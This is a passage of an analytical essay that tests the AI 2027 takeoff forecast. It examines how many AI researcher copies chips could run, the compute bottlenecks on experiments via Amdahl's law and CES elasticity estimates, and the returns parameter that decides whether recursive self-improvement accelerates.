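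Long reasoning uses up memory too. A copy generating 400 tokens per second fills the 20,000-token record in Dean's example in 50 seconds, and then has to summarize or discard what it wrote. With records of 200,000 tokens, a chip would hold 44 copies at the same speed, rather than 440. AI 2027 partly avoids this problem by giving Agent-3 a more compact memory that stores lists of numbers instead of text, but this technology is speculative. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that shortages of computing power will be worst for the long texts that AI agents work with.

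### Could the chips do the arithmetic?

Dean's calculation covers the time chips spend reading memory but not doing arithmetic. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 10 trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion operations per token. At 80 million tokens per second, that is 1.6 × 10²¹ operations per second. An H100-equivalent can do at most about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, even at the low precision Dean assumed, so 500,000 of them can do at most about 2 × 10²¹ per second. The chips running AI 2027's workforce would therefore have to operate at about 80% of their theoretical maximum.

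In practice, chips serving models fall well short of this. Epoch AI assumed 5–30% utilization for OpenAI in 2025. At those rates, OpenBrain's chips would run between 12,500 and 75,000 copies of a ten-trillion-parameter model at 400 tokens per second, rather than 200,000. A specialized chip with faster memory would do better because its arithmetic units would spend less time waiting.

But a superhuman coder may not need ten trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters per token, at least 30 times fewer. It also estimated that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens per day on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 460 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, OpenBrain's 500,000 chips would run about 570,000 copies. AI 2027's figure of 200,000 copies is too high for a ten-trillion-parameter model on chips used as inefficiently as in 2025,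 but too low for a model the size of GPT-5.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to assigning any chips to AI researchers, because those chips are then unavailable for experiments. It argues that an AI is not worth running unless its ideas are better than those of the best human. This objection has limited force against Dean's allocation, which assigned 6% of computing power to AI researchers in late 2027 and 35% to experiments. Halving the workforce would increase the computing power for experiments by less than a tenth. Dean kept the share at 6% because a larger workforce would not have enough chips for its experiments.

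### Chips and agents in 2026

Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, and growth so far has been close to that. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. By November, Epoch AI had found that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, 15 million would become about 100 million in two years. There are some signs that growth is slowing, but Epoch AI did not find them statistically significant.

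The leading company's stock of AI chips is also near the forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. It would reach OpenBrain's 10 million around April 2027 if it kept quadrupling each year, or around August if it only tripled. However, reaching 10 million by April 2027 would require about 20% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI had at most about 12% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the top companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total supply, but that this becomes harder as their share increases.

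Customers want these chips too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Dean expected the leading company to cut the share of its computing power that serves customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, even as customers offered to pay more for it. The company could easily set aside 5% or 6% to run AI researchers, but if it depends on revenue from customers, it may not be able to spare the much larger share needed for experiments and training.

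Published tests show speeds below AI 2027's. In Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, DeepSeek V4 Pro generated 216 tokens per second on recent Nvidia hardware when serving one request, about half the speed AI 2027 assumes for each of its 200,000 copies. In another test, on a slightly older type of chip, it served 64 requests at once at 40 tokens per second each. Total output was about 12 times higher, but each request ran at less than a fifth of the speed. Running as many copies as AI 2027 assumes, at the speed it assumes, therefore depends on hardware like Dean's specialized chip. The industry seems to be moving that way, since Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

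Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025 on the tasks its models could do, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. They took the median from two methods of converting tokens into human workdays. Counting tokens at the speed of human thought, which they put at 380 words per minute, gave 80 million workers. Counting the tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks gave 2.4 million to 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gave only about 100,000. A year later, Epoch AI wrote that the chips being built could support more agents than the US has workers. These estimates make the number of copies one of the better-supported parts of AI 2027, but they count agents working on separate tasks and are little evidence of how well 50,000 would work together on research.

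### How fast is AI labour growing?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse made a broader estimate, that AI cognitive labour was growing about 25-fold per year, an increase of 2,400%. They combined growth in the computing power for training models, the computing power for running them and the efficiency of algorithms. Human research effort grows by less than 5% per year. A 2,400% increase is about 600 times as large as a 4% increase, so they wrote that AI labour was growing more than 500 times faster.

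This compares growth rates, not amounts of work. If AI did 1% as much research as humans today and its research effort grew 25-fold each year, it would overtake humans in about 17 months. Total research effort would then grow at close to the AI rate. Overtaking would take three years if AI research effort grew 4.6-fold each year, the recent growth rate of capacity for running agents, and almost five years if it grew 2.6-fold, the growth rate of computing capacity alone.

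Critics object that the comparison includes AI's gains from better algorithms and more computing power but counts only the number of human researchers, who also get better computers and instruments every year. They are right, but correcting for this would change little. If better tools raised each human researcher's output by 5% per year, AI labour would still be growing more than 200 times faster.

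Continued growth of 25 times per year is more doubtful. The trends behind the figure depend on each other, since companies would probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. Many technologies also improve quickly at first and then slow down. However, the computing power used for training has already grown through many factors of ten without stopping. The figure also combines improvements in the quality of each AI with growth in the number of copies, as if enough mediocre researchers could replace one excellent one.

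### A million copies are not a million minds

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 human reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of missing a bug, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. But if 100 copies of an AI share a blind spot that covers 10% of bugs, they will all miss those bugs, and adding more copies will not help.

When copies pool their judgements, correlated errors limit the gain in accuracy. If n estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million copies' estimates is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. This matters most for decisions such as which experiment to run or whether a result is real. It matters less when the copies divide up work, since a million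 of them can still write a million separate pieces of code.

In their speed-up estimates, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a lack of diversity among copies would multiply research speed by 0.8 to 1 for superhuman coders, which can still ask human colleagues for a fresh view. Their estimate for superhuman AI researchers, which they called a wild guess, was 0.28 to 0.95. At the low end, shared blind spots would reduce research speed by almost three-quarters. A company could limit the loss by training several different models, but that would leave less computing power for other work.

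Large teams also have to coordinate. A team of 50,000 agents has 1.25 billion possible pairs, so each agent can follow only a tiny part of what the others are doing. The agents have to divide the research, avoid repeating each other's work and combine the results. In AI 2027, Agent-3 is weak at large-scale coordination, and OpenBrain trains it on research problems that a thousand copies have to solve together. Research steps that depend on earlier ones cannot be done in parallel at all. In July 2026, Epoch AI argued that such limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration of technology even with millions of virtual researchers.

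However, copies can share what they learn much more easily than people can. A company can train its model on what some copies have learned and give the new weights to all of them, as OpenBrain does every day with Agent-2 in AI 2027. At 30 times human speed, 200,000 copies would do more than 16,000 years of thinking in a day. Every copy would start the next day with whatever part of that experience the training captured, even if it was small. Epoch AI suggests that AIs could pick up missing skills very quickly this way. The same update can also spread a mistaken lesson to every copy, so a company would have reason to keep older versions running as a check.

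## How much faster research goes with more AI workers and the same computers

AI workers need chips to run and more chips to test their ideas. In AI 2027, superhuman coders supply 900 times as much labour as the human researchers (30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed), but the chips for experiments stay the same. Under that limit, AI 2027 estimates that research goes 5 times as fast with superhuman coders and 25 times as fast with superhuman AI researchers. Both figures describe the pace at one moment. Whether the pace keeps rising also depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

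### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster, the whole process goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster. If researchers spend 60% of their time coding and the rest waiting for experiments, discussing results and deciding what to try next, their work as a whole would then go about 2.5 times faster, since 1 / (0.4 + 0.006) ≈ 2.5. Infinitely fast coding would barely improve on that. For faster coding alone to make research 5 times faster, coding would have to take up about 81% of the researchers' time.

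The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this reasoning to the whole takeoff. Building a model also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. A multiplier of 2,000 is possible only if almost none of them stay slow. The discussion under the essay gives an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is little help with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, and research cannot go more than 100 times faster.

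Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection. Amdahl's law assumes that the tasks stay the same, but a better researcher can choose better tasks. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and the other half carrying them out. An AI that chooses instantly but doesn't speed up the experiments makes research twice as fast. If its experiments are also three times as informative, progress is six times as fast.

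The essay responds that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will likely learn long after coding. This is a fair point about the superhuman coder, whose definition doesn't require it to choose experiments.

The objection is weaker against the superhuman AI researcher. As a commenter pointed out, that milestone requires an AI that does the best human researcher's whole job 30 times faster. Even the ten stubborn activities would go 30 times faster, which raises the limit in the example from 100 to 3,000. One of AI 2027's authors endorsed this reply, and the essay's author accepted that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. They still disagreed about how long it would take to build such an AI, and the commenter still thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high.

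The definition removes slow human tasks from the calculation but not slow experiments. A training run that takes a week on a given set of chips takes a week no matter who designed it. Automated research is therefore limited by how much the researchers can learn from a fixed amount of computing.

### The separate gains behind the coder's 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland built their estimate for the superhuman coder from four ways that cheap, fast coding could get more out of the same chips, and one drawback:

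- **Concentrating chips on the best project (1.5 to 3 times faster).** Companies normally divide their chips among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. A top team that went from a fifth of the chips to all of them might go only 1.5 times faster. With almost instant coding, it could go about five times faster.
- **Smaller experiments (1.2 to 2).** Once coding takes almost no time, any saving in computing directly speeds up research. Teams would shrink their experiments and favour kinds of research that need less computing.
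- **Less waste (1.2 to 2).** AI coders could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it once the result is clear. Even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching.
- **More elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5).** One run could test several variables or rule out more alternative explanations.
- **Lack of diversity (0.8 to 1).** Copies of one model share blind spots.

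Multiplying the middles of these ranges gives about 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and called it a guess. They noted that superhuman coders would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which the list leaves out. But the same method gave an implausibly high number for the superhuman AI researcher, which suggests that its estimate for coders may also be too high.

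The largest gain depends on how unequal a company's projects are. If five projects are equally valuable, running them one after another at five times the speed finishes all five no sooner than running them side by side. The gains also overlap, because a company that has already shrunk its experiments has less waste left to remove. Multiplying the two factors therefore counts some savings twice.

### Three estimates for the automated researcher

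Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier in three ways. The first extended the list above, starting from the coder's speed-up and adding further gains from concentrating chips, stopping experiments early, shrinking them and making them more elaborate. They allowed a factor of 2 to 8 for better judgement from having many more researchers think about each decision, and 1.5 to 5 for the higher quality of each researcher. They also applied a larger penalty for lack of diversity. The product was 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900.

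They set this number aside because it felt too high, without identifying which factor was wrong. They considered the other two methods, which gave 26 and 24, more reliable.

The second method begins with a thought experiment in which every researcher at the company works 30 times faster, but the chips do not. For each hour of a researcher's thinking, there is then only one-thirtieth as much computing. To estimate how much that would hurt, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls:

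| Poll | Ten times as much computing | A tenth as much computing |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll on research speed (n = 185) | 1.2 to 2 times as fast, toward the high end | Not reported |
| Slack poll of AI safety researchers (n = 6) | 1.18 times as fast | 0.6 times as fast |

The Slack respondents' work seemed to need less computing than research at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore lowered the last figure from 0.6 to 0.4, and estimated that cutting computing to a thirtieth would leave research at 22% of its speed. Multiplying a 30-fold speedup by 22% gives a speedup of about 7 times.

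The next step is to have 30 times as many workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would speed up research by a factor of only 3, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6, because experiments are already the bottleneck. The extra workers could put more thought into designing and analyzing each experiment, or do research that needs few experiments, such as theory.

The third step replaces the company's mixed staff with copies of its best people. In the survey that gave 3.25 for research taste alone, the eight respondents' median answer for all skills together was that a company staffed entirely at the level of its best researcher would go 6.25 times faster than one staffed at the level of its median researcher. A real company is somewhere between the two, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took half of the gain in multiplicative terms, the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. Finally, they multiplied by roughly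 a half for lost diversity:

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

The adjustment from 0.6 to 0.4 has a large effect. If each tenfold cut in computing reduces research speed by the same factor, the poll's original answer of 0.6 gives 14 instead of 7 for the first step, and a final multiplier of about 50. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted by Inference Magazine, guessed that ten times more computing would make the Gemini programme about five times faster. If each tenfold cut likewise makes research five times slower, the first step gives 2.8 and the final multiplier is about 10. Nobody in either poll or on the Gemini team had run the experiment, so 10 and 50 are both guesses.

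The third method relied on an earlier survey, from March 2024, of five current and former employees of leading AI companies. Respondents imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, while computing grew at its usual rate. They estimated that overall AI progress would go between 1.5 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, since only about half of overall progress comes from software, and multiplied by 2.5 to account for having the best researchers. The result was a speedup of 24 times, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

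The agreement between 24 and 26, which they found surprising, is weaker support than it looks because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 from the survey of eight people. If that factor is wrong, both results are wrong in the same direction. The ranges are also so wide that the two medians could easily be close by chance.

The survey of five also suggests that the first method may overestimate the speedup. The same people estimated individual gains, such as those from catching bugs before an experiment or running it at a smaller scale. Multiplied together, their estimates averaged 14, nearly three times the 5 they gave when asked about the total. The coder's multiplier comes from the same kind of multiplication. If it is too high by the same factor, the correct figure is about 2 rather than 5.8.

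### When workers and chips need each other

Economists have a standard way to describe two inputs that can partly replace each other, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Applied to AI research, it is:

pace of progress = [a × chips^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Chips, labour and the pace of progress all start at 1, which represents their present level. The weight a is the importance of chips at that starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace chips. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but when σ is below 1, they are complements and the shortage limits progress however much labour there is. When σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to chips^a × labour^(1 − a), known as Cobb-Douglas.

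With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/labour) when the chips stay fixed. Doubling labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast, and multiplying labour by 900 makes it 1.998 times as fast. Infinite labour would make it twice as fast, because the chips' term stays at 0.5 even when labour's term shrinks to zero.

Equal weights imply that 1% more labour and 1% more chips would help equally today. Spending suggests that chips matter more. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of the cost. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that computing takes 59–75% of research spending at leading AI companies, or about two-thirds. The table shows how much faster progress goes with 900 times more labour under both weightings:

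| Elasticity | Equal weights | Two-thirds weight on chips | Ceiling with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.7 | None |
| 2.58 | about 300 | about 160 | None |

In AI 2027's second method, 900 times more labour makes research about 10 times faster, leaving out the factor of 2.5 for better researchers. In this table, that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83 with equal weights, or 1 with two-thirds of the weight on chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore allowed for a serious shortage of chips, but assumed that extra labour could make up for it fairly well.

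Evidence from other industries suggests a lower elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives economists' estimates equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7, for labour and capital in American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of computing would soon stop any acceleration. At 0.7 with equal weights, 900 times more labour gives a factor of 4.5 instead of 10, which would reduce AI 2027's multiplier of 25 to about 11.

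Forethought, a research nonprofit, considers these estimates a poor guide to AI. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested the formula on a change of several hundredfold. They also measure only what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies reorganize production around whatever is abundant, and measured elasticities are closer to 1. Fast AI workers might complete that reorganization in days or weeks. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, and leave out the effect of workers being smarter.

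Forethought also judges elasticities by the ceiling each one puts on the speedup. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, could speed up progress only about fivefold. Forethought finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and favours an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. With 900 times more labour and equal weights, that range gives multipliers from 10 to 30. This argument depends on intuitions about what superintelligent researchers could do, which is much of what the elasticity is supposed to measure. The points about extrapolation and reorganization are stronger, and they are reasons to want an estimate from AI companies.

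### Evidence from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave the first such estimate. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, Whitfill and Wu estimated headcount, wages, research compute and the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. A company with an elasticity of 0.5 would increase its computing per worker by about 40%, one with an elasticity of 1 would double it, and one with an elasticity of 2 would quadruple it. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research they want to do, and that AI contributed no research labour before 2025.

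In the baseline version, the input is the amount of computing. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and computing per worker rose by an even larger proportion. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing was 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. At that value, a shortage of chips would not prevent even very large speed-ups.

The second version measures the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which usually happens when buyers have no good replacement for something that is getting more expensive. The estimated elasticity this time was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate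 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether experiments must grow with the leading models. If they don't have to, cheaper computing now lets researchers run far more of them. If they do, most of that gain disappears.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used to train models, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, which that version is supposed to measure. The regression also controls for training computing, so the one-third assumption puts nearly the same variable on both sides of the equation. That leaves little for prices to explain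 and probably pushes the estimate toward zero.

The baseline estimate is sensitive to how computing is priced, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 under an alternative calculation. Whitfill and Wu described their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but this drop changes labour and computing from substitutes to complements. With equal weights, the lower estimate implies that 900 times more labour would speed up research about 15 times, rather than 300. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

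A later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts as an experiment, but it also shows how little outsiders know about the amount of computing used for experiments.

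Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. With equal weights, 0.61 would mean that 900 times more labour makes research only about 3 times faster. But the figure comes from an Epoch AI model of economic automation, not from new data on AI research, and it describes how well some research tasks can replace others. Tadepalli's model also covers only the computing that runs AI workers and explicitly leaves out computing for experiments, so its elasticity is not a new estimate of the bottleneck from computing for experiments.

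### Small experiments in place of large ones

Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over to the full-size one, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu included a factor for this gain in their second version and found that a constant gain does not change the elasticity. It would raise the pace of research once, but to keep getting around the shortage of chips, AI researchers would have to keep improving at drawing conclusions from smaller experiments.

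Forethought argues that more AI workers could speed up research even with the same computers. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of any given ability, so the same chips can run more experiments at that level. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments close to the size of the leading models. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is good evidence against a near-zero elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, even if only experiments of that size matter. It is weaker evidence about a 900-fold increase in labour, since AI companies' staff grew by a factor of two or three a year.

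Other evidence suggests that small experiments miss some of the benefit of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms made training 2.5 times more efficient per year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some improvements evidently help more as models grow, so a researcher who tests one on a small model would underrate or discard it. Skilled researchers can partly correct for this by training models of several small sizes and extending the trend, but the correction becomes less reliable the further they extend it.

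AI 2027 relies even more on research taste. The CES formula could count smarter workers as additional labour, in which case the ceiling would still apply. But if better judgement makes each experiment twice as informative, the company has in effect doubled its supply of experiments without buying chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland treated taste this way, so their multiplier can keep rising after extra labour stops helping. They acknowledged that returns would diminish sharply without better choices of experiments. Their multipliers of 250 and 2,000 therefore depend on how much better an AI could become than the best human at choosing experiments.

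They thought there was room for at least a thousandfold improvement, because the best researchers are far ahead of the median and show no sign of approaching a limit. AI companies' very high pay for top researchers supports the claim that the best are far ahead, since a company short of chips would have little reason to pay so much if talent could not make up for some of the shortage. But pay is not evidence about abilities beyond the human range, and the estimate of the gap between the best and the median comes from a survey of eight people.

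According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics accept that smarter researchers could use chips more efficiently, but only once AIs are better than human researchers, so superhuman coders would not yet provide that benefit. Alexander answers that many small gains are available earlier, such as speeding up the same researchers, and that these gains compound.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which updates the AI Futures Project's forecasts from AI 2027, accounts more explicitly for the limited computing available for experiments. In the model, further improvements in coding matter less and less as that computing runs short, and the fastest takeoffs come mainly from better research taste. In some simulations, progress stalls until the company gets more chips. Lifland put the chance of a fast takeoff slightly above the model's estimate, partly because a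 company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing.

Experiments could narrow the range of plausible multipliers. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, and testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues proposed varying the amount of labour as well, with AI workers as a cheaper substitute for human ones. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Testing whether a small-scale discovery works at full size would be the most informative but also the most expensive, because it requires a full-size training run. Ho and Whitfill pointed out that few organizations have enough chips for one.

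## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Better AI speeds up the research that improves it, but further discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out. For a takeoff to last only months, the speedup must keep outweighing the added difficulty, so that each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last.

This loop is often called recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for strong feedback. Weak feedback already exists, since AI writes most of the leading companies' code, but people disagree about how strong it will become.

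### The threshold

Let S be the total research effort spent on AI software so far, and let A be the software's efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. The returns parameter r is the number of times A doubles when S doubles. If both start at 1:

A = S^r

Now suppose AIs do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips, so research effort accumulates in proportion to A. With a suitable unit of time:

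dS/dt = A = S^r

Dividing by S gives the growth rate of S, which is S^(r − 1). As research accumulates, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, which makes growth exponential, and keeps rising if r is above 1. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* states the test in plain terms as whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips is fixed.

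When r is 2, the solution is S = 1/(1 − t). Total effort reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Each doubling also makes the software four times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. By then the software is 256 times as efficient as at the start. The formula goes to infinity at two years, so it must stop describing real software before that.

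For any r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3.1 years |
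| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 0.59 | 6, 3.6, 2.1, 1.3 | 1.2 years |

Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, named the two outcomes a "software singularity" and a "software fizzle", according to *The AI explosion might never happen*. The table shows a less sharp divide than these names suggest. With r at 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes three years, compared with five years without acceleration. The times also depend on the starting pace. If full automation immediately makes research five times faster, every time in the table shrinks to a fifth, and even a "fizzle" with r at 0.8 produces a thousandfold gain in two and a half years.

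### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill made this comparison for three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values both above and below the threshold of 1.

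Davidson and Tom Houlden used similar trends in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They started with how quickly the computing needed for a given level of AI performance falls. They then raised their estimates because better software also lets AI do new things, and converted all the gains into an equivalent number of extra workers. Their range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale puts about 58% of it above 1.

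Their model also includes an initial speed-up from automation and a limit on how efficient software can become. Returns get worse as software approaches that limit. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

AI 2027's examples imply higher returns, with r at about 4 in one and 2.3 in another. The milestones give somewhat lower figures. From the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, total effort grows 2.25-fold and the multiplier tenfold, so r is ln 10 / ln 2.25, or about 2.8. Over the last gap, effort grows 3.4-fold and the multiplier eightfold, so r is 1.7. All of these values exceed the threshold, but most also exceed the central estimates from past progress.

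Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, turned Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a timetable. The 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Davidson. They split r into two parts:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ, with r = λ/β

E is the research effort at a given moment, λ is how strongly the pace of progress responds to more effort, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If E grows in proportion to A, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on the recent pace of software progress. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

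A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate each other's work, so economic models usually keep λ at or below 1, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) does. When effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, many pairs of λ and β fit the data equally well, provided their ratio is the same. It is therefore more reasonable to lower both numbers and keep the ratio at 1.39 than to lower λ to 1 and leave β at 1.01, which would put r just below the threshold and eliminate the acceleration. With λ at 1 and the ratio unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

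The timetable also starts from today's pace of progress. If automated researchers made progress five times faster from the beginning, the 17 months would shrink to less than four.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r could differ from these estimates. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as research effort, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. Some algorithms, including the transformer behind today's language models, help much more when training runs are large, so r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than it was in the past. The estimates could also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. They also count a smarter AI only as a larger number of AIs, which may undervalue it.

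Based on these estimates, a reasonable central guess is that r is slightly above 1. The estimates are not independent, since they rely on similar efficiency trends and Davidson contributed to two of them. None comes from a period when AI did most of the research.

### What the simple model leaves out

The derivation assumes that doubling AI labour doubles useful research effort. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits research, useful effort grows more slowly, perhaps as A^q with q below 1. Then dS/dt = S^(qr), and progress accelerates only if q × r is above 1. With r at 1.4, q must be above about 0.71. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends partly on how easily labour can replace computing, which is disputed.

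Tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit how much research can speed up, as Amdahl's law implies. In a model by Davidson and other economists, progress can still accelerate if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues, who cite the model, know of no data on which tasks will remain unautomated. Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, expects such limits to persist. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he predicts that adding agents and computing will produce more and more loss and repetition, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

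Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AIs can generate their own training material where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of coding. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this is why people who expect a fast takeoff think AI research will be among the easiest work to automate. In biology, feedback may instead have to come from slow and expensive experiments. A data shortage might therefore leave AI 2027's superintelligent AI researcher on schedule but delay the step to superintelligence in every field.

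Finally, r must eventually fall below 1, because a chip can do only so much useful work per second. Nobody knows how far away that point is. Ord notes that progress could also stop earlier, for example at the best that neural networks can do, even if some other kind of algorithm could do much better. The takeoff would then level off, possibly short of superintelligence.

### Retraining time

A company often has to train a new model before an improvement can add to its research workforce, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. The simple model leaves out this delay. In that model, if r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the fourth takes only 2.1 months, which is shorter than one of those runs.

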